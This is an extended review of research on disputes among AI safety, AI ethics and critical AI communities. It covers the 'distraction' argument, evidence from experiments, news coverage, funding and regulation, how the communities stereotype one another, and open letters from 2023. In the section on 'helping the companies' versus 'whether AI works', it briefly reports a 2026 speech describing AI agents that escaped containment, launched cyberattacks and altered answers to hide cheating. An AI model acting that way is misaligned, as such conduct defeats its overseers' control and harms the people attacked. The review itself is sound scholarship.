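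Researchers who study controversies have become more doubtful about the value of controversies. In 2025 Marres, Christian Katzenbach, Anders Kristian Munk and Anna Jobin introduced a journal issue on the subject with an essay subtitled "The controversy is not the situation". Human-IST's *New publication and special issue on the controversiality of AI* (2025) summarises their warning that disputes over AI can limit public participation as well as widen it. A public argument among experts can limit participation by reinforcing the idea that experts should settle the question. The Parrots case fits this pattern, since the workshop rated it as an argument among experts even though it concerned technology that hundreds of millions of people would soon use.

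Companies can also profit from controversy. Stanusch and Rogers take up an argument from the super-controversy article that AI firms openly discuss the harms of their products to disarm critics, and that publicity about a product's dangers can make it seem more valuable.

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, raises a more basic objection in *The uncontroversial ‘thingness’ of AI* (2023). She argues that people who debate whether AI will be good or bad assume, without noticing, that there is a definite thing to debate. Each new controversy strengthens the impression that AI is a single thing with powers of its own, which attracts more investment. Suchman attributes this to "a strategic vagueness that serves the interests of its promoters" (quoted by Downes, a commentator on learning technology). Bender later made a similar case against the term "artificial intelligence".

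Suchman's objection applies better to some disputes than to others. The argument over deep learning as a route to general intelligence does take "AI" for granted. But ProPublica investigated one scoring program, and the Parrots paper is about language models. The Warwick team and its experts classified both as "AI controversies". The label helped them see that the same few companies were involved in dispute after dispute, but it also made a court's purchase of flawed software look like just another development in AI.

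The preprint *Artificial Intelligence as Political Antagonism* questions whether the public is having a controversy about AI. It analyses 1,148,092 comments on 4,244 YouTube videos from the French news channel TF1, posted between March 2022 and May 2024, and compares AI with electric vehicles, nuclear technology and climate change. It finds little sign of a distinct public forming around AI. Commenters mostly attacked elites and institutions, and treated AI as a symbol of their power. The preprint draws on the political theorist Ernesto Laclau, who held that people with different grievances can unite against a common opponent without agreeing on anything else.

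Comments under news videos often express anger at elites whatever the subject, so they support only limited conclusions about the French public. The preprint's criticism of method is stronger. The Warwick team, worried that existing disputes were too narrow, invited more people to articulate problems with AI. The preprint objects that this still treats informed critique as the proper way to take part. Someone who distrusts the government and sees AI as its latest instrument has a political position, but would have struggled to express it with five cardboard strips.

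### Following the ethics and safety dispute itself

The British consultation took place more than a year before the open letters of 2023, and the team's Twitter data end in 2022, so neither covers the period when the communities were quarrelling openly. The project's researchers did notice the change. The programme for their Berlin conference, HIIG's *Shifting AI Controversies* (2023), lists an evening panel called "Not my Existential Risk!", moderated by Marres, with speakers from AlgorithmWatch and a Canadian civil liberties group.

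Several newer studies cover parts of the dispute and divide the field in different ways. *Game changer* examined testimony to the US Congress and AI manifestos from 2023, and found sharp divisions between "pro-tech" groups, which stressed innovation and economic benefits, and "pro-rights" groups, which put both human rights and safety first. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) separates existential-risk advocates, accelerationists and critical AI scholars, but represents each with a single text. The existential-risk text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which many of the safety experts in McLean's interviews criticised, so it represents the whole community poorly.

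*From paperclips to bombs* found that discussion on LessWrong moved towards more tangible risks after ChatGPT's release. Most of the forum's authors wrote about the full range of risks, and the forum did not split into ideological camps, though a forum where members vet one another may be unusually good at avoiding splits. The findings count against the idea that safety writers care only about distant catastrophe.

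Koçak and colleagues measured how often people on opposite sides of debates about AI contradict each other. They paired optimistic and pessimistic arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast and asked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions. The conclusions were incompatible in 82% of pairs on existential risk, 37% on AI's effect on jobs, and 26% on its effect on human relationships. Critics of existential-risk talk want people to discuss nearer concerns, including jobs and relationships, on which opponents often make different points rather than contradictory ones.

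Stanusch and Rogers's work on OpenAI comes closest to a controversy study of safety and present harms. In November 2023 the company's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within five days. Stanusch and Rogers collected about 1,900 posts from LinkedIn and 1,700 from X (formerly Twitter), though only about 280 of the X posts mentioned Altman or OpenAI. On LinkedIn they found talk of superhuman AI, which they label "longtermism", along with hero worship of Altman and doubts about whether governments could regulate the technology. On X they also found people demanding regulation and objecting to racism and the dominance of white men in the industry. They conclude that the industry uses talk of the future to override criticism of the present.

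Their "longtermism" includes both posts expressing fear of extinction and posts welcoming another leap towards general intelligence. Treating warnings and enthusiasm as one outlook hides an important division among people who had warned about AI. Two of the four directors who dismissed Altman had ties to effective altruism. Altman and those directors had all spoken of the dangers of advanced AI, yet they ended up on opposite sides. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought Altman back, and many of them held shares whose value depended on the outcome. At Google, by contrast, thousands of employees had backed a critic against the management.

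A full study of the 2023 quarrel would now be difficult. The Warwick team could search Twitter's entire archive through a free service for academics, but that service closed in 2023. Stanusch and Rogers had to copy posts from individual accounts and could see only a few hundred from each account per day.

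## Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

The *distraction argument* is the claim that focusing on future catastrophe draws attention, money or regulation away from present harms. Roytburg and Miller call the result "deferred justice", because people already harmed by AI must wait while others deal with speculative risks. The worry is older than ChatGPT. One arts and humanities expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that it is easy to tell vivid stories about AGI, but that this doesn't make AGI the greatest risk.

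The argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms spread in 2023. A *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in *Scientific American* that "AI doomers" were trying to "focus the world's attention on the fantasy of all-powerful machines". The argument returned in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television presenter Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that a constant focus on such scenarios had made the situation worse. Ball (2026) also called such talk a distraction in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, and *Jacobin*'s *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) made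 a similar case from the left.

Writers on this question don't all mean the same thing by "distraction". Extinction talk could make the public worry less about present harms, crowd those harms out of the news, take money from research on them, or draw regulators' attention to other problems. Any of these could happen without the others. For example, newspapers might neglect biased software while lawmakers regulate it.

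*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* reconstructs the distraction argument in two steps: extinction talk increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates, and leads companies and politicians to concentrate on future systems; these effects then distract from present harms. The paper replies that nobody has shown extinction talk to be the cause, since the success of ChatGPT explains the rise in investment at least as well. It also denies that attention is always zero-sum, though it concedes that there are some trade-offs. For instance, cleaning bias out of training data may do little to prevent an AI takeover. One of the paper's authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter.

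*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) makes another reply, close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. It argues that the damage AI does to society now could worsen other existential risks. This gives people who fear extinction a reason to care about present harms, but a foundation with one grant to give still has to choose which problem to fund.

### Public concern

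The best evidence on any version of the distraction claim comes from three experiments by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people through the survey platform Prolific, with samples balanced for gender and ideology. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans in February 2024, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans in June.

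Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read only about existential risks from AI, another only about immediate risks and the third only about AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large the impact would be.

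The existential headlines did change minds about existential risk. They raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and by 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction argument is right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. These are the effects of the existential headlines on those ratings:

| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
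|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if the headlines had no effect, and the adjustment allows for the number of hypotheses tested. Six of the seven effects are increases, but only one of those is statistically significant. The seventh, a fall in perceived impact in Study 2, narrowly misses the usual threshold of 0.05. It deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests, but it did not recur in Study 3. That study was larger, and its figures imply that a true fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point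 scale is unlikely.

Hoes and Gilardi do not seem to have wanted to defend the safety community. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a LessWrong post that welcomes their result, criticizes Hoes for calling existential risk "sci-fi doom" when announcing it.

A participant in an AI safety course surveyed 82 people and found something similar, though the sample is too small to add much evidence. Those who answered questions about AI safety first were no less concerned about bias and were more supportive of policies against it.

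However, a rating scale can miss distraction because participants could give both kinds of risk a nine, whereas a newspaper's front page and a minister's schedule have limited room. Asking participants about biased software also reminds them that it exists. Hoes and Gilardi also had some participants rank the risks, which forces a choice, but their article concentrates on the ratings.

The experiments also give little evidence about effects over years. The control group read no headlines, but its members had presumably seen some of the previous year's news about extinction, so the comparison shows only the effect of five more headlines in the minutes after reading them. A longer encounter can have a much larger effect. At the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, a talk and discussion raised the self-selected audience's median probability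 of existential catastrophe from 50% to 70%. The reported changes were all in views about existential risk, so nobody knows whether the attendees' other worries shrank.

In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The first version of the distraction argument has been tested as a claim about how individuals react to what they read and is unsupported, but its long-term form has not been tested.

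### News coverage and searches

Extinction takes up less of the news than its critics might expect. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, used a language model to classify 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could count in several categories:

| Category | Share of articles |
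|---|---|
| Societal risks, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive material | 8.3% |
| Existential risks | 7.2% |
| Environmental risks | 1.9% |

The environment is the only present harm in the study that gets less coverage than extinction, by a factor of nearly four. That fits Bender's complaint to the BBC, quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), that companies say "look over here" and tell people to ignore the environmental destruction and exploited labour. But the low share could have many causes, and the study doesn't show that environmental coverage fell when extinction coverage rose.

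Right-leaning outlets covered existential risk more than left-leaning ones (9.1% of articles against 6.8%) and the environment less (0.7% against 2.4%). In the United States, though, they gave more coverage to discrimination and toxic content, which *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same team, found in 36.1% of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9% of those from left-leaning ones. But much of the right's concern was that AI is biased against conservatives, which is not what most AI ethics researchers have in mind.

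These figures are averages over almost three years, so extinction could have dominated coverage for a few months in 2023 without the averages showing it. They also count a front-page story the same as a short item on an inside page. The global team could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles it wanted, partly because of paywalls. In a check, the language model put about 15% of the harms in a clearly wrong category.

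Two studies compare periods. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that the share of danger-related language rose from 1.76% to 2.19% after ChatGPT's release, and that journalists wrote more often of "AI risks" without saying which ones. This vagueness may be a subtler form of distraction, since a government can claim to be tackling "AI risks" whichever risks it addresses. *Setting the AI Agenda* found a shift towards short-term risks in Swedish opinion pieces, which also counts against the idea that talk of extinction displaces talk of present harms, but it had only 74 articles from 2000 to October 2023.

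Google searches are another measure of attention. *Examining Popular Arguments* relies on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which estimated how interest in existential risk affected searches for 14 topics, people and organisations associated mainly with present harms. Grunewald works in AI governance, is closer to the safety community and wrote the analysis for effective altruists. The estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero for ten of the 14. Of the other four, it was positive for Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League and negative for "copyright" and "AI ethics".

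The small negative effect on searches for "AI ethics" is the result that best supports the distraction argument, although total searches for the term rose over the period. The estimate depends on the assumption that nothing unmeasured drives both kinds of search, which is unlikely, and Grunewald calls the evidence weak. Critics of extinction talk may even gain an audience from it, because journalists want someone to give the other side. The media version of the distraction argument has been only weakly tested, and most of the evidence so far is against it.

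### Research money

The early grants don't show that organisations working on present harms lost money once extinction became a popular subject, which is the simplest form of the funding claim. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. That November, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on present harms but didn't say over how long.

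Grunewald collected these figures too, and they are a small selection. Foundations take months to decide on a grant, so awards made in 2023 may reflect earlier priorities. Research on ethics has kept growing, but this doesn't show how much larger the field would have been without the talk of extinction.

A stronger form of the claim is that talk of extinction reduces present-harm work's share of money and talent. Funding for that work could grow every year and still be a shrinking part of the total, and a talented student might choose safety because it has more fellowships. Testing this would require funding totals for AI ethics and critical AI, which are still missing. Even a falling share would not prove displacement, because a donor who pays for research on extinction might otherwise have paid for pandemic prevention or malaria nets rather than an audit of hiring software. So far, weak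 tests have found no sign of an outright loss, and the claim about shares remains untested.

### Regulation

Timnit Gebru argued in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that executives market their systems as superintelligent and lobby for "self-policing and self-regulation" to avoid liability under existing laws. She calls this "regulatory capture", in which an industry controls the rules meant to restrain it.

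Lawmakers have generally continued to deal with present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came after the extinction statement and covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference, though introducing a bill takes little effort. In California in 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk. Some legislators have adopted the distraction argument themselves. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords warned that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers.

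There is better evidence of displacement at international meetings and in specialised institutions. At the Bletchley summit, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and only one with democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were better places to address present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments* makes a similar defence, comparing the event to a climate summit that leaves habitat loss aside. But a summit can have lasting effects, and this one launched Britain's AI Safety Institute. Most companies' safety frameworks also lack thresholds for racial discrimination, which may be another sign of displacement. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas create a "visibility gap" around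 documented harms. These examples fit that argument well, but they don't show whether officials would otherwise have spent their time on discrimination.

In the 27-country study, African outlets covered existential risk less than outlets in any other region, and societal risks more. If wealthy countries focus international rules on extinction, African readers may have to live under those rules despite having heard little about the risk.

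Gebru's claim about motive is harder to assess, because companies have used both arguments. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, was sceptical of speculative predictions and said that current problems deserved full attention. The claim of capture is untested, but a researcher could use lobbying records to check whether companies whose leaders warn of extinction fight liability laws harder than other companies do. The broader claim that extinction talk stops legislation on present harms is weakly tested and looks wrong for the United States, where there is the most evidence.

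### The reverse worry

Some people in AI safety fear that attention to present harms distracts from the risk of extinction. If a dangerous system could arrive within a few years, and reliable safeguards take years to develop, a government that deals with today's problems first may run out of time. *Big bang, low bar* makes a similar argument in reply to the *Nature* editorial, objecting that critics want to push existential risk "aside, or into the distant future".

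Newsom's veto may be an example. One of his objections was that the bill concentrated on the largest models and overlooked dangers from smaller ones. But he also worried about burdening California's AI companies, and that concern alone might have led him to veto it.

Talking about present harms may also win support for regulation more easily than talking about extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for campaigning or policy organisations, so they have a practical interest in which messages work. Their advice would help the safety community only if the resulting laws also covered its concerns.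 A law protecting call-centre workers, for example, might not require anyone to test a model for hidden goals.

The reverse worry, that talk of present harms distracts from extinction risk, is essentially untested. Hoes and Gilardi's public data could provide a first test, since one of their groups read only about immediate harms.

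## How accurately each community describes the others

Five descriptions recur in what members of these communities say about one another:

- AI safety people are committed longtermists who discount present suffering.
- AI ethics people deny that AI is capable.
- AI safety serves the companies it warns about.
- AI ethics is only about bias, or isn't technical.
- Critical AI scholars oppose technology and offer no remedies.

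Each of these claims is about most members of a community, so a quotation from one famous member can't prove it. No published study seems to have asked people in one community to estimate the opinions of another and then checked the estimates. Surveys, papers and public statements allow an indirect test, which works much better for claims about the AI safety community than for claims about the other two.

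### Longtermism and present suffering

The first charge comes partly from inside AI safety, where two of McLean's interviewees complained that colleagues dismissed racism and sexism. Gebru and Torres make a broader charge by listing longtermism among the movements behind the race to AGI. The description is true only if most safety researchers put the far future first and care less about people suffering now as a result.

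Even among effective altruists, whose movement shaped AI safety's priorities, many don't fit the description. In spring 2024 AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, surveyed about 250 effective altruists who spent more than five hours a week on a cause. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, only about 25% thought that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, and about 45% disagreed. AE Studio also gave $40 for each eligible respondent to a charity the respondent chose. Among the effective altruists, 33 chose GiveWell's fund for its top charities, which mostly work on global health, and 17 chose the Long-Term Future Fund.

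A researcher on the larger EA Survey objected in a comment on these results that the movement is split rather than lukewarm. The most engaged members favour work on AI risk and biosecurity, while less engaged ones lean towards global poverty. In the survey's 2024 round, which had about 1,850 respondents, highly engaged members wanted to give 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to near-term causes that help people. They also wanted a large share for animals, so more than half would still have gone to present problems. The EA Survey is the better guide to priorities because its respondents divided up resources, while AE Studio's respondents rated how promising each cause was and could call them all promising.

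Neither figure covers safety researchers in general, and people don't need to be longtermists to worry about a danger they expect in their own lifetime. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, who now works on AI safety, gives a more ordinary reason in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026): he found it unbearable to leave the future to chance "for my children and grandchildren". Still, concern about AI risk and longtermism were linked in the EA Survey, where respondents who rated AI risk highly wanted to give longtermist causes almost twice as much as other respondents did.

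The description fits some of AI safety's founders and a sizeable minority of effective altruists, but there is much less evidence for its claim that safety researchers discount present suffering.

### Whether AI works

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention a habit of dismissing AI ethics as a community of "AI capability deniers", but they don't quote anyone who does it. Kagan-Kans's complaint that the left has mocked or ignored AI is similar, but it is about a political movement rather than a research field.

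Some ethics papers argue something similar. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite one arguing that fears of losing control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. But that claim is about products in use, and a welfare agency's fraud detector can be useless in the same year that a laboratory's best model performs remarkably well. Narayanan, a well-known critic of AI hype, co-wrote the November 2026 essay predicting that capabilities will keep improving quickly.

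The most relevant figures come from *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 327 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle language. Respondents who saw the carbon footprint of large models as a major concern, a typical worry in AI ethics, were less likely to think that models trained on text and images could understand language, though the correlation was weak (−0.28). A smaller pattern went the other way, with people who worried about carbon and misuse tending to take AGI seriously. Women (46%) and members of underrepresented minorities (53%) were more likely than respondents overall (36%) to find it plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war.

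So the stereotype had some truth in 2022, as a weak tendency. The survey came before ChatGPT, and a flat denial is much harder to defend now. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, from September 2026, described AI agents that had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating. An ethics researcher who blames those incidents on careless companies still has to accept that the agents were capable of them.

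### Helping the companies

Gebru and Torres accuse the AGI movement of using talk of safety to avoid accountability. This could mean that safety researchers want to help the companies, or that their work helps the companies whether or not they intend it to. The events of autumn 2026 count against the first claim and partly support the second.

BNN Bloomberg's *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reports that a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic left the industry in September and accused both companies of "playing with our lives". Two weeks later, Bengio told the Security Council that the companies admit their products could be catastrophic "yet offer no convincing technical solutions". On 8 October he called on safety-minded staff to leave the frontier laboratories. *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026)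 reports that, within a week, Hinton and Bengio had joined a letter calling for an international regulator and public disclosure of AI breaches. In November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety criticised Anthropic.

People who wanted to serve the companies would be unlikely to do this, and such views were not new. In 2024, AE Studio also surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). More than 60% supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically. The respondents had volunteered through online forums, so the true share could be quite different.

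Bengio's letter is also the best evidence for the critics' second claim. Bengio argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the usual excuses for racing, that China might get there first or that only one's own company would use the technology morally, and doesn't expect governments to regulate in time. The letter also quotes Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned in September. If his account is accurate, worried people are helping to run a race they would like to stop. He describes colleagues who had accepted the race as inevitable, kept their heads down and tried to make their own work safe, even if they thought there was "a decent chance" of things spiralling out of control.

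There is a serious case for staying, and Bengio declines to judge those who do, because they have information and resources that outsiders lack. If everyone who cared about safety left, those who remained would presumably take more risks. Bengio has an interest in the outcome, since the letter recruits for LawZero, a non-profit he founded to build safer AI. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it.

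Safety papers don't look like company publicity either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 38 papers that seriously try to bridge the two fields, and 13 of these discuss public oversight backed by real knowledge and authority. One calls for auditing standards "independent of the firms being audited". Describing safety research as company publicity is unfair to many researchers' motives, but it may be right about the effect of some work done inside the companies.

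### Bias and technical work

Roytburg and Miller give a polite version of the fourth description. They propose to join the "normative commitments" of ethics with the "technical guarantees" that safety research seeks, wording that assigns the technical work to safety.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics papers focus especially on algorithmic bias and fairness, but also cover AI's effects on the climate, the use of algorithms to manage workers and the collection of data without consent. The claim that the field isn't technical is wrong. Ethics researchers have worked out the mathematics of the trade-off between fairness and accuracy. They use autoencoders, networks that compress data and reconstruct it, to find bias in a model's internal representations. Some study how to stop jailbreaking, in which users get around a model's safeguards. Some methods, such as tracing the circuits inside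 a language model, are still used almost exclusively in safety research.

The stereotype may survive because of which ethics papers safety researchers read. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the few papers that engage with the other field to the great majority that don't. Between 42% and 50% of the engaged papers, depending on the type of engagement, deal with discrimination and related harms, compared with 35% of the rest. But 18% to 25% work on methods for measuring or reducing unfairness, compared with 30% of the rest. A safety researcher who reads only the engaged papers will therefore read a lot about discrimination and relatively little about these methods. This explanation is tentative because the figures combine papers from both fields and the individual differences aren't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

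### Opposition and remedies

Jacob Metcalf reports a mild form of the last description in peer review, where reviewers had found papers about power in AI too negative. The description is partly accurate. When Bender and Muldowney call responsible use of "AI" an untenable middle ground, they reject much of what the industry now sells. But Bender also objects to grouping unrelated technologies under one name, and that objection leaves people free to judge each technology on its merits. Gebru and Torres likewise prefer systems that have a specific application and that engineers can test. They oppose building AGI, which is a much narrower position than opposing technology.

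The claim that critical scholars offer no remedies is weaker still. Gebru led the work that proposed datasheets, standard documents that record what a dataset contains and how it was assembled. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list datasheets among the field's practical methods. They also found that 7 of the 26 most confrontational ethics papers discuss enforceable public oversight, compared with 1 of the 21 ethics papers that try to bridge the fields. With numbers this small, the gap could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the harshest critics propose the least.

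An engineer may still feel that critics offer nothing, because many of their remedies, such as a ban, a lawsuit or a decision not to buy the software, don't improve the model. These are remedies only to someone who thinks the system might be better left unused. Nobody has surveyed critical scholars as a group, so the share who would reject AI altogether is unknown.

### How well researchers predict each other's opinions

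Research on misperception has stayed inside single fields. Bo and colleagues surveyed ethics and safety researchers together but asked about research methods rather than about the other camp. In the fullest study of this kind, Michael and colleagues asked NLP researchers whether they agreed with a series of statements and what percentage of their colleagues would agree. These are some of the results:

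| Statement | Average prediction | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important NLP problem | 47% | 17% |
| The main ethical problems come down to data quality and accuracy | 47% | 25% |
| NLP should make more use of insights from other disciplines | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 65% | 88% |
| Most research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 36% | 50% |
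| A model trained only on text could understand language | 49% | 51% |

The first row shows the largest error in the survey, but guesswork may explain part of it. When people don't know what their colleagues think, their guesses scatter and average about 50%. This alone would make any very popular or very unpopular opinion look misjudged, and the first four rows all fit that pattern. The row on explainable models is better evidence of a false impression, because opinion was evenly split and the average guess was well below half. The 5% of respondents who were completely confident in their predictions made the largest errors.

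AE Studio found similar mistakes in 2024. Effective altruists predicted that more than 40% of their community would want longtermist causes to be the main focus, but only about 25% did. Most alignment researchers did not expect AGI within five years but believed that their colleagues did. They were good at predicting which lines of research their colleagues found promising, so they knew their field fairly well. *Community polls on alignment controversies II* also reports that people had "very different intuitions" about where the alignment community stands.

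In both surveys, researchers underestimated how many colleagues wanted more contact with other disciplines. More than 55% of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed wanted this, which was more than respondents had expected. A junior researcher might avoid working with the other field because they expect disapproval from colleagues who would welcome the collaboration. Michael and colleagues make the same point about any topic that researchers avoid because they wrongly think their field doesn't value it.

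### From a few famous people to a whole field

An outsider who knows a field mainly through its best-known members can misjudge how common a view is, even if they quote everyone accurately. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 people, 15 of the 20 best-known members hold a certain view, as do 200 of the other 980, so 21.5% of the field holds it. But if an outsider gets 80% of their impressions from the famous 20 and the rest from everyone else, the view will seem to have about 64% support.

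The surveys show signs of this process. Only 18% of Michael and colleagues' respondents posted regularly on Twitter, while 58% followed it without posting much, so a minority wrote most of what the rest read. Money can have the same effect as fame. AE Studio noticed that the best-funded causes were closer to what effective altruists thought their community believed than to what it actually believed. Someone judging AI safety by its largest donors would probably misjudge it in the same way. Similarly, a safety researcher who remembers three hostile ethics papers may never have seen the more than 1,700 that weren't hostile.

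Most collaborations stay within one field, so few people have a co-author who could correct their view of the other communities. More contact might help, but in these surveys people misjudge even colleagues they meet all the time. A survey of the three communities could test whether famous members cause the errors. It would ask respondents for their own view on each of the five descriptions, their estimate for each community, and the names that came to mind as they made it. If people who thought of the same few names made the same errors, that would be good evidence for this explanation.

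## Letters and campaigns that joined the communities

People can sign the same letter even when they misjudge one another's opinions. Since 2023, AI safety researchers have campaigned alongside ethics researchers, critical scholars, unions, churches and conservative broadcasters. Lists of signatures and bill sponsors are the best record of these alliances. Sponsorship is stronger evidence than a signature, because sponsoring a bill takes months of work and makes enemies, while signing a letter takes a minute.

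### The call for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the time to write safety protocols, which independent experts would audit. The letter also asked for regulators dedicated to AI, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and public money for safety research. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio signed it.

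The letter's first footnote begins by citing the Stochastic Parrots paper. Three days after the letter came out, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) rejected it in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They agreed with the letter about watermarks and that unelected technology executives should not decide such questions. But they thought its talk of "powerful digital minds" came from longtermism and drew attention away from exploited workers, stolen data, synthetic media and the concentration of power. They wanted laws that force companies to disclose their training data and model architectures, and that hold the builders of a system accountable for what it produces. They also wanted a say for the people AI affects most, such as gig workers, artists and migrants who face automated border controls.

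Margaret Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the Musk Foundation gave the institute about $4.2 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor.

The two documents have more in common than this suggests. Both call for watermarks and for holding companies responsible for the harm they cause. The claim that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms is a little unfair, since it opens with questions about propaganda and lost jobs. But it proposed nothing for data workers or artists, and it left laboratories and experts to draft the safety rules. So the ethics side refused mainly because of who was asking and their reasons for asking.

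The laboratories did not pause, and most of the signers hadn't expected them to, judging by *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper that two MIT students wrote for a course. The students emailed 143 early signers, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause, and a large majority did not foresee the apocalypse that parts of the letter describe. They wanted to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down, or to get the attention of regulators and the public. Many worried about misinformation, job losses and the concentration of power, all concerns that the Parrots authors could have endorsed.

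The sample is small, and people with doubts may have been more eager to explain themselves. But if it is roughly representative, many signers had concerns closer to the critics' than to those in the letter.

### One sentence about extinction

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it when it was released, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023). Yann LeCun did not sign. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists four signers from Anthropic's leadership.

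Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, tried to preempt the distraction argument. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, he said governments and companies should address the risk of extinction as well as immediate problems such as malicious use and misinformation. Critics responded to the one-sentence statement itself, which included none of this. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) asked why anyone would single out extinction during a pandemic, a war that had made nuclear weapons an imminent threat, and climate change. It added that if industry leaders really thought their next models might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres.

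That is a good argument against the company heads, who gave up nothing by signing. It is weaker against the academics, because someone can expect a danger in ten years and want to prepare for it now.

Although the statement was short, its signers did not all agree on what it said. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed it and then saw the headlines. He explained that week, in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, that he does not think AI threatens humanity with extinction. He thinks the risk is similar to that of pandemics and nuclear war, and worth taking seriously without panic, and he had understood the statement to mean the same.

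That October, the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a letter proposing three American policies to deal with "both present harms and emerging threats". The letter was much less famous than the other two, but the partnership proved more important.

### From one ban to thirty-three principles

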